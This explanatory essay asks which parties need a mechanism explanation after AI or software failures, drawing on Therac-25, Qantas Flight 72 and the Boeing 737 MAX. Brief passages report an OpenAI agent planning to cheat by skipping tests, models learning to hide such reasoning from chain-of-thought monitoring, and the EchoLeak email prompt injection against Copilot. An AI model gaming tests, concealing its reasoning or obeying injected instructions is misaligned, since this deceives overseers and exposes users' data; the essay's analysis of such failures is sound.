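# Who needs an explanation when an AI system fails, and why

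## Who asks why an AI system failed, and what they mean by why

When an AI system injures someone, leaks private data or wrongly refuses a loan, the people involved ask why. Such an event is called an AI incident, in which an AI or software system causes harm or comes close to causing it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD and the EU AI Act count only harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also accepts near misses. After an incident, the company that built the system wants to know what to change. An injured person may want to know who will pay, and a licensing authority has to decide whether the system may run again. Some of these questions can be answered without knowing how the system works inside. The case for interpretability research, the study of a trained model's internal workings,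 depends partly on which questions do require that knowledge.

Two specialists in safety-critical software disagreed about this in April 2017 in *Validating AI driven systems*, a thread on the System Safety mailing list. The systems engineer Les Chambers (2017) opened the thread by quoting a magazine article about a self-driving car steered by a neural network. The article warned that if such a car hit a tree or sat at a green light, its own engineers "may struggle to isolate the reason for any single action".

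Peter Ladkin (2017), a retired professor at Bielefeld University, did not see a major problem. After a self-driving car misbehaves, he wrote, the questions are "those of liability and rectification". The manufacturer may have to discover why its network behaved as it did. It was not clear to him that anyone else must, "certainly not the licensing authorities, who can just withdraw a licence to operate". Engineers might repair the system just by identifying the parameter values that led to the anomaly and keeping the system away from them. He made an exception for programs that predict illness, because preventive treatment can itself alter a patient's life and a doctor needs a better reason for it than a machine's prediction. He also made an exception for fully automated emergency systems in nuclear power plants, though he doubted that anyone would build them soon.

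Martyn Thomas, whose specialities include safety-critical software (*Professor Martyn Thomas CBE*, Gresham College), replied the same day. Thomas (2017) asked whether the licence should be withdrawn only from the copy of the software that had misbehaved, or also from all other copies and any related programs. He doubted that politicians would accept permanently losing a whole fleet after one accident, or even a few dozen, if the cars still crashed less often per mile than human drivers. He also thought that an "acceptable story (true or false)", supplied afterwards, might be enough, without understanding the decision. The human brain appears to explain some of its own actions this way. Ladkin agreed that the exact mechanism was secondary, but he wanted more than a story. He thought a good explanation of a decision also explains why the alternatives were not chosen.

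Thomas's objection about the fleet is the harder one to answer. An authority that cannot keep the cars off the road permanently must eventually decide whether to let them back, and it needs grounds for that decision. Ladkin himself gave a reason to think that test results alone are poor grounds. Two months later, in *Explainability of "Algorithms"* (2017), he imagined a network that had avoided children running into the road in a million test cases. He asked what statistics could show that it would not fail in the next ten real cases, and concluded that one must know something about how the network behaves. He was writing about confidence in a system before it fails, but a decision to restore a licence requires the same confidence.

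The "acceptable story" can be false and mislead people who act on it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that cites "employment stability" in its explanation, although its model does not use it. That explanation may satisfy a rejected applicant who only wants the matter closed, but another applicant might stay in an unwanted job for two years to improve the next application.

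### Six parties and what each has to do

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, sorted the people who want explanations into eight groups, based on their purpose and when they need the explanation. A list of six groups is enough for failures.

| Party | What it has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Change the system or its surroundings so that the failure does not recur | From the first hours, often for months |
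| Regulator | Permit, restrict, suspend or restore operation | Before release, soon after an incident, and again before a return to service |
| Insurer | Pay or refuse a claim, then reprice or drop the cover | Weeks or months after, and at renewal |
| Court | Decide whether someone must pay or answer for the harm | Often years after |
| Victim | Seek compensation or get a decision reversed | As soon as the harm is known, within legal deadlines |
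| User | Decide whether to rely on the system's next output | At the moment of use |

Victims and users are overlapping but distinct groups. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of the responses to 1,060 incidents, puts harmed users and harmed non-users in separate categories. A driver can switch off a driver-assistance feature, but a pedestrian in front of the car cannot. The study also shows that responses to the same incident can differ widely. Over TikTok's handling of children's data in the Netherlands, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €750,000 for lacking a privacy notice in Dutch, a violation that did not depend on how its software worked. A consumer organisation filed a €1.5 billion claim over unlawful data collection.

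Incident reports have no settled purpose because the parties want different things. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on whether a report should contain enough information for a causal analysis or only flag an event for someone else to investigate.

### Four kinds of explanation

People mean different things when they ask why an AI system failed. In an invented example, a delivery robot crosses a cycle lane at dusk and hits a cyclist who is crouching to check a tyre.

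A record-based explanation uses logs and other records to state what the system received, what it did and when. For example, at 17:42:10 the camera captured the cyclist four metres ahead. The robot's image-recognition network labelled her a road marking, the robot kept moving at two metres per second, and it struck her two seconds later.

A mechanism explanation describes how the system's code or learned internals turned the input into the harmful output. An example is that the network had learned to treat bright parallel stripes as paint, and the reflective strips on the cyclist's jacket triggered that response strongly enough to outweigh the signs of a person.

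An organisational explanation describes the human decisions that let the failure happen. For example, a manager cancelled the dusk tests to meet a launch date, and nobody checked whether the training images included people in reflective clothing.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Without the strips on the jacket, the network would have labelled the cyclist a person and the robot would have stopped.

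All four explanations can be true at once, and they support different actions. The developer could confine the robot to daylight based on the record alone, or use the counterfactual as a reason to add pictures of people in reflective jackets to the training data. The mechanism explanation would help the developer tell whether the new training had removed the stripe shortcut or only taught the network to handle jackets, so that it would still fail on other striped objects. A court asking whether the company took reasonable care would examine the cancelled tests most closely.

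Counterfactual explanations rarely require anyone to look inside the system. Engineers can replay the scene with the strips edited out and see whether the label changes. This matters for the law because Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, found that legal demands for explanation mostly concern whether and how particular factors affected a decision. They judged that AI systems could generally meet such demands, though sometimes with great practical difficulty. The weakness of counterfactual explanations is that one decision usually has several true ones, and the party giving the explanation can pick among them. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller loan, but doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she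 were a man.

A technical method may show that a model gives weight to a certain feature, but McDermid and colleagues argue that it cannot show there was a good reason for this. The justification has to come from an organisational explanation, given by the people who chose the data and trained the model.

### What the records hold, and what interpretability tries to add

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule that later fails, and another programmer can often find it by reading the code. A neural network instead passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results and sends a new number on. Developers do not choose the weights by hand but use a training procedure, which repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce them.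 As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The program code contains the instructions for multiplying, adding and adjusting, and it could be identical for a network that recognises crouching cyclists and one that does not. The two networks would differ in their weights, which may number in the billions and carry no labels.

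Test scores cannot show why a network produces its outputs, since two networks can perform alike for different reasons. McDermid and colleagues compared two networks that predicted whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1%. A method that estimates each input's influence showed that one network gave almost no importance to age and gender, while the other gave them noticeably more. A regulator choosing between the two would want to know that. But methods of this type identify which inputs matter and do not explain how the network computes its output from them.

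An investigator looks first at the log, a time-stamped record that a system keeps as it runs. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a full log for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser) includes the instructions, web pages and tool results the agent received, the actions it took, and the inputs and outputs of the filters and other code around the model. Such a log may show, for instance, that an email contained a hidden instruction and that the agent abandoned its user's task straight after reading it.

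Outsiders often lack the records needed to explain a failure. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw through which an email containing a hidden command could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether the model had failed to tell the command from a user's request or had told them apart and complied anyway. They wrote that investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning text and documentation of the defences to diagnose the failure more rigorously and judge whether the fix was adequate.

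That reasoning text is the chain of thought, which a model writes before it answers or acts. It sometimes helps explain why the model acted as it did. During one evaluation, for example, an OpenAI agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But the text does not always match the process that produces the action. Training can widen this gap, because penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. A chain of thought is therefore best treated as one more record, which shows what the model wrote but does not establish what caused the action.

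Interpretability research starts from a network's weights and its activations (the numbers passed between layers while it runs). Barez and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic" for work that examines these internals and also tests causal claims. To test such a claim, a researcher suppresses or alters a component and checks whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

It is uncertain how much mechanistic interpretability can explain about a realistic failure. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it operated live websites. About a third of its 2,071 actions referred to something that was not in the list of available actions, often a search box that the page did not have. A simple classifier that read the model's activations before it wrote anything predicted these errors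 with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activations in the direction the classifier had found corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions, but a minor change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of this effect. The researchers could explain the failure's mechanism only in part, and their best attempt to adjust specific components fixed 8.9% of the errors.

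Other investigators are further from using such tools. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, says they are unlikely to be practical for claims in the near term. Researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are, and using them requires a level of model access that raises trade-secret and security concerns for the developer.

### Four grounds and one test

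A party might need a mechanism explanation for any of four reasons. The first is repair, or rectification, which means changing the system or its surroundings so that the failure does not recur. Ladkin granted that the manufacturer has this need.

In licensing, an authority decides whether to permit, suspend or restore a system's operation. A record of what happened may be enough for it to suspend the system, but to restore operation it needs to judge how the system will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

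Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or to answer for it in court. How much explanation is needed to establish it depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable if they caused the injury. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that under US product liability law, a person injured by a poor design can recover damages without the court considering how the manufacturer chose that design. The organisational explanation matters more when the claimant has to prove carelessness.

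Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. The wording of the question matters when someone contests a decision. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why a system denied someone credit, which is about the model, from asking why that person is not creditworthy, which is about the world. A model that relies on a convenient proxy may predict accurately without giving any insight into the applicant's finances.

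Explanations also take time and effort, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that society does not demand one unless someone can act on it. This suggests asking, for each incident and each party, whether a mechanism explanation would have changed what the party did. In the invented case, an authority would probably suspend the robots the next morning whatever the engineers knew about stripes. But if the engineers could show that the shortcut existed in only one version of the software, the authority might suspend only that version, which would answer Thomas's question about one instance or all of them.

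Most parties act without a mechanism explanation because nobody has one to give them. If a regulator grounds a fleet or a jury awards damages without knowing the mechanism, that does not prove that knowing it would have changed nothing. Better evidence of whether a party needs a mechanism explanation is what it asked for and could not get, and what it did when an explanation arrived late.

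## How Therac-25 and Qantas Flight 72 were repaired

Developers have the clearest need for an explanation of a failure's mechanism, but they can sometimes make a sound repair without one. The maker of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, redesigned a switch assembly that it suspected of causing an overdose, but the machine overdosed four more patients. Airbus never learned what had triggered the fault on Qantas Flight 72, but accident investigators judged its repair sufficient. Both systems ran conventional software, so engineers could look for errors in the code.

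### The Therac-25 and the suspected switch

State-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven Therac-25s in the United States and Canada. The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target, which produced X-rays. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, either magnets to spread the electron beam or the target and a filter for X-rays. In a third position, a mirror let the operator use a light to position the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off. A beam fired with the turntable in the wrong position could deliver a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that block an action until it is safe) to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software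 checks instead.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The hospital physicist in Marietta, Georgia, estimated that the first patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. He asked AECL, the manufacturer, whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers told him it could not.

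The second overdose happened seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed. Operators did this routinely because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. The operator kept pressing the key until the machine shut down fully. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

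AECL could not reproduce the fault. Its engineers suspected a brief failure in one of three microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer as a three-bit code. When they wired in the suspected errors, they found that a single wrong bit could make the position ambiguous. AECL redesigned the system so that the computer could still read the position if one switch failed, and it added a software check on the turntable's movement. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. But it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the exact cause.

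Others proposed a repair that did not depend on knowing the cause. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended adding a potentiometer to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to install such a check and to make the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate fault, so that the operator could not just continue the treatment. AECL reduced the number of retries allowed from five to three but did not install the independent check.

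AECL's safety claim also made the next overdose harder to recognise. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital staff looked for other causes and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL told them that no malfunction could have caused the injury. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out a malfunction because of the claimed improvement in safety. The Yakima case counts against Thomas's view that an "acceptable story" might be enough, because an unproven story discouraged the people best placed to notice the fault from suspecting the machine.

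### Two errors in the program

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to move through the remaining entries. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the one she had requested, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

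AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital returned the machine to service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine overdosed another man. Both men died of their injuries.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the overdose depended on how fast she edited the prescription. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him he had to type quickly. Hager had found a counterfactual explanation: if the operator had edited more slowly, the machine would not have delivered the overdose. AECL could act on this straight away, and it told hospitals to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and disable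 the switch beneath it.

The error was a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. After the operator entered the treatment mode, one task looked up the beam settings and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was meant to check for edits during that time. But after its first short delay, a routine cleared the flag that activated this check, so the program missed later edits. Meanwhile, a separate task read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to match. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the machine combined the strong beam for X-rays with the turntable position for electrons. The concentrated beam saturated the radiation detectors, which then indicated a low dose.

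The second error emerged in January 1987, again in Yakima. While the machine prepared for treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. Any value other than zero made the program check the turntable's position. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass:

(255 + 1) mod 256 = 0

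The program then skipped the position check. The operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, while the turntable was still in the mirror position, so the patient received an overdose. AECL's measurements implied a dose of 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. Ed Miller of the FDA thought the Hamilton accident had probably happened in the same way, in which case the microswitch repair had not fixed its cause.

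By the time of this accident, AECL had known the mechanism of the Tyler overdoses for months. Correcting that error alone would not have protected the patient in Yakima, because the counter was in a different part of the program. But AECL's quality assurance manager said the wider changes planned after Tyler, which hospitals had not yet received, would have prevented the accident. They included a circuit, independent of the software, that would shut off the beam after one excessive pulse.

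### What the FDA required

The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and asked AECL for a corrective action plan. It also rejected AECL's notice to hospitals about the up-arrow key because the notice did not describe the defect or how dangerous it could be. Over the following months, the FDA asked for a detailed description of the software, an analysis of how each change would affect the rest of the program, and a documented test plan. AECL replied that it had no single test plan because it had tested the hardware and software over many years.

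After the second Yakima accident, the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. By then the FDA had explanations for both programming errors. But the director of its radiological products division wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. He thought it was reasonable to expect AECL's plan to correct the problems found at Tyler, but he wasn't confident about the system as a whole. The FDA therefore required an interlock on the turntable as well as corrections to the known software problems.

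Under the final plan of July 1987, AECL would correct the two errors and add an independent circuit to shut off the beam and a potentiometer to show the turntable's position. The beam could no longer start with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions. An outside consultant inspected the code and found no faulty paths in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy. The inspection could not provide high confidence in those functions, so AECL added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Miller wrote that the FDA could not be certain that AECL had found every software problem, but he was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

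The older Therac-20 is good evidence for this approach, because its software contained the same editing error that killed two men in Tyler, but its protective circuits kept the beam off. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his machine whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced this nuisance to the unusual ways the students edited the treatment settings.

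Nobody has established which errors caused the overdoses in Marietta and Hamilton or the first one in Yakima. The new circuit would work without this knowledge, because it would respond to an excessive pulse whatever its cause. Leveson and Turner concluded that correcting individual bugs does not make a system safe, because complex software will always contain others. They also pointed to organisational failures behind the accidents, since AECL had no proper procedure for following up reports of injuries and had left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis.

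### How false readings pitched Flight 72 down

On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. More than 60 passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and the movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, twelve of them seriously. The aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, within three minutes, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

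The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, published its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), three years later. The bureau found that the aircraft's flight control computers had commanded both movements in response to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The computers were designed to prevent this by pushing the nose down.

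Three sensor units supplied the angle. The computers normally used the average of the readings from units 1 and 2, and compared each reading with the median of all three. If either reading was too far from the median, the computers ignored both and held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. If the false reading lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit that produced it for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with the median or applying their usual limit on how fast the value could change.

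A short spike could therefore start the 1.2-second hold without causing the computers to reject the unit. If a second spike was present when the hold ended, it passed the filter. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation in which unit 1 read 50.6° and unit 2 read 2.3°. The computers would then have used

(50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26°

Two protective functions responded to this false angle. One commanded 4° of movement from the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that tilt the aircraft up or down, and the other commanded a further 6°. The total of 10° matched the flight recorder data. For nearly two seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

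Airbus had introduced this weakness in 1991 or 1992, when it redesigned the algorithm to solve a problem found in flight tests. Its engineers had considered sensors that jumped to a wrong value or drifted from the right one, but had not fully considered frequent spikes, which neither Airbus nor the sensor's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had seen before.

### Why the trigger remained unknown

The ATSB found that unit 1's processor had intermittently sent the flight computers the value of one measurement under the label of another, but it could not determine what had started this. The same unit had behaved in the same way in 2006, and a similar unit did so on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. Including Flight 72, these were the only three known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation.

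The fault left investigators little to examine, because each affected unit worked normally after a restart, passed extensive tests and had stored no fault messages. They considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including transmissions from a naval station near Learmonth. They found each unlikely.

Another possible cause was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip and altering its data. Such particles are always present at cruising altitude, and the affected units lacked the error correction that Northrop Grumman built into later ones. But the investigators thought it very unlikely that particles would produce the same effect twice in one unit without also affecting many others. They had no practical way to test the two units at a suitable facility and did not determine whether a particle was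 the cause.

### Why the repair was sufficient

Eight days after the accident, before the cause was known, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off the relevant parts of a sensor unit if a particular fault warning appeared. When the spikes recurred on the other Qantas aircraft that December, the crew did so within 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a pitch-down. But the procedure did not stop all of the false data, and Airbus revised it the following week.

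The permanent repair was a new algorithm in the flight control computers that had no 1.2-second hold and rejected a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle readings became inconsistent or oscillated. Qantas had the first version on all its A330s by November 2009. The ATSB was satisfied that this dealt with the problem, and told passengers and crews they could be confident the same type of accident would not happen again.

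That confidence rested on knowing how the spikes had led to the pitch-down. False angle readings could move the elevators only through the flight control computers, and Airbus had changed how the computers handled those readings. The Airbus A320 could carry the same model of sensor unit, but it used a different algorithm and the fault did not affect it. Airbus also checked how the A330's computers handled spikes of different sizes, lengths and frequencies in every other measurement from the units, and it changed several more algorithms. Engineers could examine all of this by supplying false readings themselves, without making a sensor unit fail.

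The low risk also made the judgement easier. The accident was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours, a rate below 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. European certification guidance allowed failures this severe at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the design had arguably met the standard before the repair.

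Airbus could protect the aircraft without an explanation of the sensor fault's mechanism, but Northrop Grumman needed one to prevent the fault itself. The ATSB wrote in its summary of the investigation that there was limited potential to redesign the sensor units without knowing the exact failure mechanism. Northrop Grumman tried adding checks that compared the outgoing data and labels with what they should have been, but these interfered with the unit's high-frequency tasks. It settled for a modification that made the unit better at detecting transmission failures and stopping the faulty output.

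### When a repair can do without the root cause

A developer can repair a system without knowing the root cause if the repair blocks every path from the fault to the harm and engineers can test that it does. AECL's microswitch repair met neither condition. It addressed false switch signals but did not fix the race condition or the counter. AECL also could not reproduce the overdose, so it could test the repair only against the errors it had assumed.

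Finding every path to the harm still requires some understanding of the system. Airbus did not know why the sensor unit had failed, but it had a complete mechanism explanation of how its own algorithm had turned two spikes into a nose-down command. A barrier placed closer to the harm requires less understanding. The Therac-25's new shutdown circuit measured the beam, so its designers did not need to know which line of code had produced an excessive pulse. Boeing's software fix for the 737 MAX likewise changed how the system responded to false sensor data.

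Engineers can build barriers like these only when they can define a dangerous output and detect it. A separate distance sensor could stop the delivery robot from the earlier example for any obstacle, and its developer could then prevent similar collisions without knowing about the stripes. A device that recognises a plausible but wrong medical prediction is much harder to build, because one that did so reliably would itself be a better predictor. The developer then has more reason to look for the cause inside the model, but may not find one. Anthropic failed to find a single root cause when it investigated its own models.

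### The A320 recall of November 2025

An Airbus recall in 2025 is harder to judge by these conditions, because investigators had not established what the repair needed to block. On 30 October, an A320 flying as JetBlue Flight 1230 suddenly lost altitude. At least 15 passengers were hurt, according to Newser's *Airbus Orders Urgent Recall for A320s After JetBlue Drop* (2025). The upset lasted four to five seconds, and the autopilot apparently stayed on and corrected the flight path, according to a notice by France's accident investigation agency cited in the System Safety mailing list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025).

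Four weeks later Airbus warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data, as Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*. Airbus was concerned about the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll, and recalled about 6,000 aircraft. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to install a serviceable version of the computer before an aircraft's first flight on 30 November.

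Most of the jets needed only a simple update in the cockpit, Kammel and Philip reported. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed a fix. Airlines had updated the rest or returned them to a safe software version, according to *single event upset*, an article from Belgium's space-weather centre, SIDC.

SIDC also wrote that the root cause was a failure of the elevator aileron computer. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* was more cautious, describing solar radiation only as a potential cause. As of late January 2026, Airbus's own preliminary study had identified the software's design only as a "possible contributing factor". The US National Transportation Safety Board was leading the investigation, and manufacturers had received more components from the aircraft for testing and possible data recovery.

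Airbus could replace software that handled corrupted data badly without proving that a particle had struck the JetBlue aircraft. The ATSB had warned in 2011 that such strikes could affect aircraft electronics and that certification rules had no specific requirements for them. If corrupted data caused the loss of altitude, and the replacement software handles such data safely, the recall removed the danger, whatever had corrupted the data. But if something else caused the loss of altitude, Airbus corrected a real weakness and left the fault that caused it in place. AECL may have done the same in 1985, when it found flaws in the Therac-25's switch design and took them to be the cause of the overdose.

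## How the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded and cleared to fly again

Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second fatal crash, and several did so without knowing the cause. Authorities in the United States and Europe took at least another 20 months to clear it to fly again, and their decisions relied on a detailed understanding of one piece of flight-control software.

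Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### How one faulty sensor led to repeated nose-down commands

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had and mounted them higher and farther forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. If the angle of attack rose too high during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

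The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, later published a review of what went wrong. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, the FAA (2020) explained. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, at 0.27° per second. A full command therefore lasted about nine seconds:

2.5° / 0.27° per second ≈ 9.3 seconds

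Pilots could interrupt the command and move the stabiliser back with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing a switch reset MCAS. If the sensor reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, by a fixed amount from its new position. If the pilots removed only 1.5° after each full 2.5° command, three cycles would leave the stabiliser 3 × (2.5° − 1.5°) = 3° out of position. As the error grew, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column. They could disable MCAS with a pair of cut-out switches, but first they had to recognise the problem while dealing with several other warnings.

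A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's sensor before mechanics installed it. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor read 74.5° shortly after take-off while the right one read 15.3°, according to preliminary findings that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) summarised in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). The flight recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabiliser. The crew used the cut-out switches but could not get the manual trim wheel to work, and lost control.

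### What the FAA knew before the second crash

The FAA had most of this explanation four months before the Ethiopian crash. Indonesian investigators gave it their first analysis of the Lion Air flight recorder on 4 November 2018, and the FAA and Boeing found that the stabiliser's movements matched repeated MCAS commands. Three days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for stopping these movements. It also told Boeing to work on the software.

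The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash, partly because of the same jet's previous flight. The sensor had given false readings then too, but the crew used the cut-out switches and landed at their destination. The FAA concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could do the same.

The FAA understood how the software worked, but it was too confident that pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the agency lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, HSToday reported. The Lion Air crash was evidence against relying on pilots, since the crew could not handle a fault that the previous crew had coped with.

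### The groundings of March 2019

China was the first country to ground the aircraft, according to Quartz's *China is the first country to ground the Boeing 737 Max*. On 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash, its aviation authority told airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX 8 by 6 p.m. In a statement quoted in DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019), the authority said the two accidents had "some degree of similarity" because both aircraft were newly delivered and crashed during take-off. It also cited its policy of zero tolerance for safety hazards. Fortune's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019) reported that the order covered 96 aircraft and that Indonesia also grounded its own.

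EASA suspended 737 MAX flights in Europe at 19:00 UTC on 12 March. It had no firm finding about the cause, and its *Airworthiness Directive* (2019) gave the reason that similar causes "cannot be excluded". The Flight Safety Foundation listed the UK, France, Germany, Australia and Singapore among other countries that had taken similar action, and noted that more than one authority had referred to the Lion Air crash.

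Canada grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March because new satellite data suggested that the two flights were similar. *Canada Grounds Boeing 737 Max as FAA Loses One of Last Allies* (Wingrove, 2019) reported that the data were inconclusive. The FAA grounded the aircraft later that day.

The FAA had received the satellite tracking data on 11 March, but they were too coarse to compare with the Lion Air flight recording. Boeing and the tracking company Aireon refined them, which the FAA said it could not do itself, according to Skift (2019). Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said that the Ethiopian track "was very close and behaved very similarly to the Lion Air flight". Investigators also found physical evidence at the crash site that the aircraft had been in a configuration that allowed MCAS to activate. Elwell still cited only "the possibility of a shared cause" in the emergency order that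 grounded the fleet, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019).

The FAA therefore wanted to know only whether the fault it had identified in November had caused the second crash, a narrower question than China had asked. FAA headquarters waited for evidence that could settle this, but engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing had recommended grounding the aircraft because the crashes seemed similar, according to Wallace in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but did not finish it because detailed flight data were missing.

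The inspector general, whose report Wallace was describing, found that the delay was in line with the FAA's usual process but called that process outdated. There was some reason for doubt at the time, as AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* quotes a passage mentioning early information about the aircraft's configuration that pointed away from MCAS. But continuing to fly could have led to the loss of another aircraft, a worse outcome than airlines losing some days of flying to an unnecessary suspension. The similarity that China cited was therefore a good reason to suspend flights, even though it was weak evidence of a shared cause.

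### What regulators required before the aircraft returned

The FAA needed a different kind of evidence to lift the ban, because it first had to establish that another false sensor reading would not cause a crash. Three of the changes it required addressed specific steps in the MCAS failure.

The new software compares both sensors and prevents MCAS from activating if their readings differ by more than 5.5°. On the Ethiopian flight they had differed by 59.2°. MCAS can now issue only one nose-down command each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and a pilot's use of the trim switches no longer resets it. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always control the aircraft with the column alone. Nobody could have specified these changes so exactly without knowing how the old software worked.

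MCAS now turns off when the sensors disagree, so the aircraft must be able to fly safely without it. EASA therefore began by asking why the aircraft needed MCAS at all. Its flight tests confirmed that the 737 MAX needed the system to comply fully with the handling rules, but remained stable and could land safely without it.

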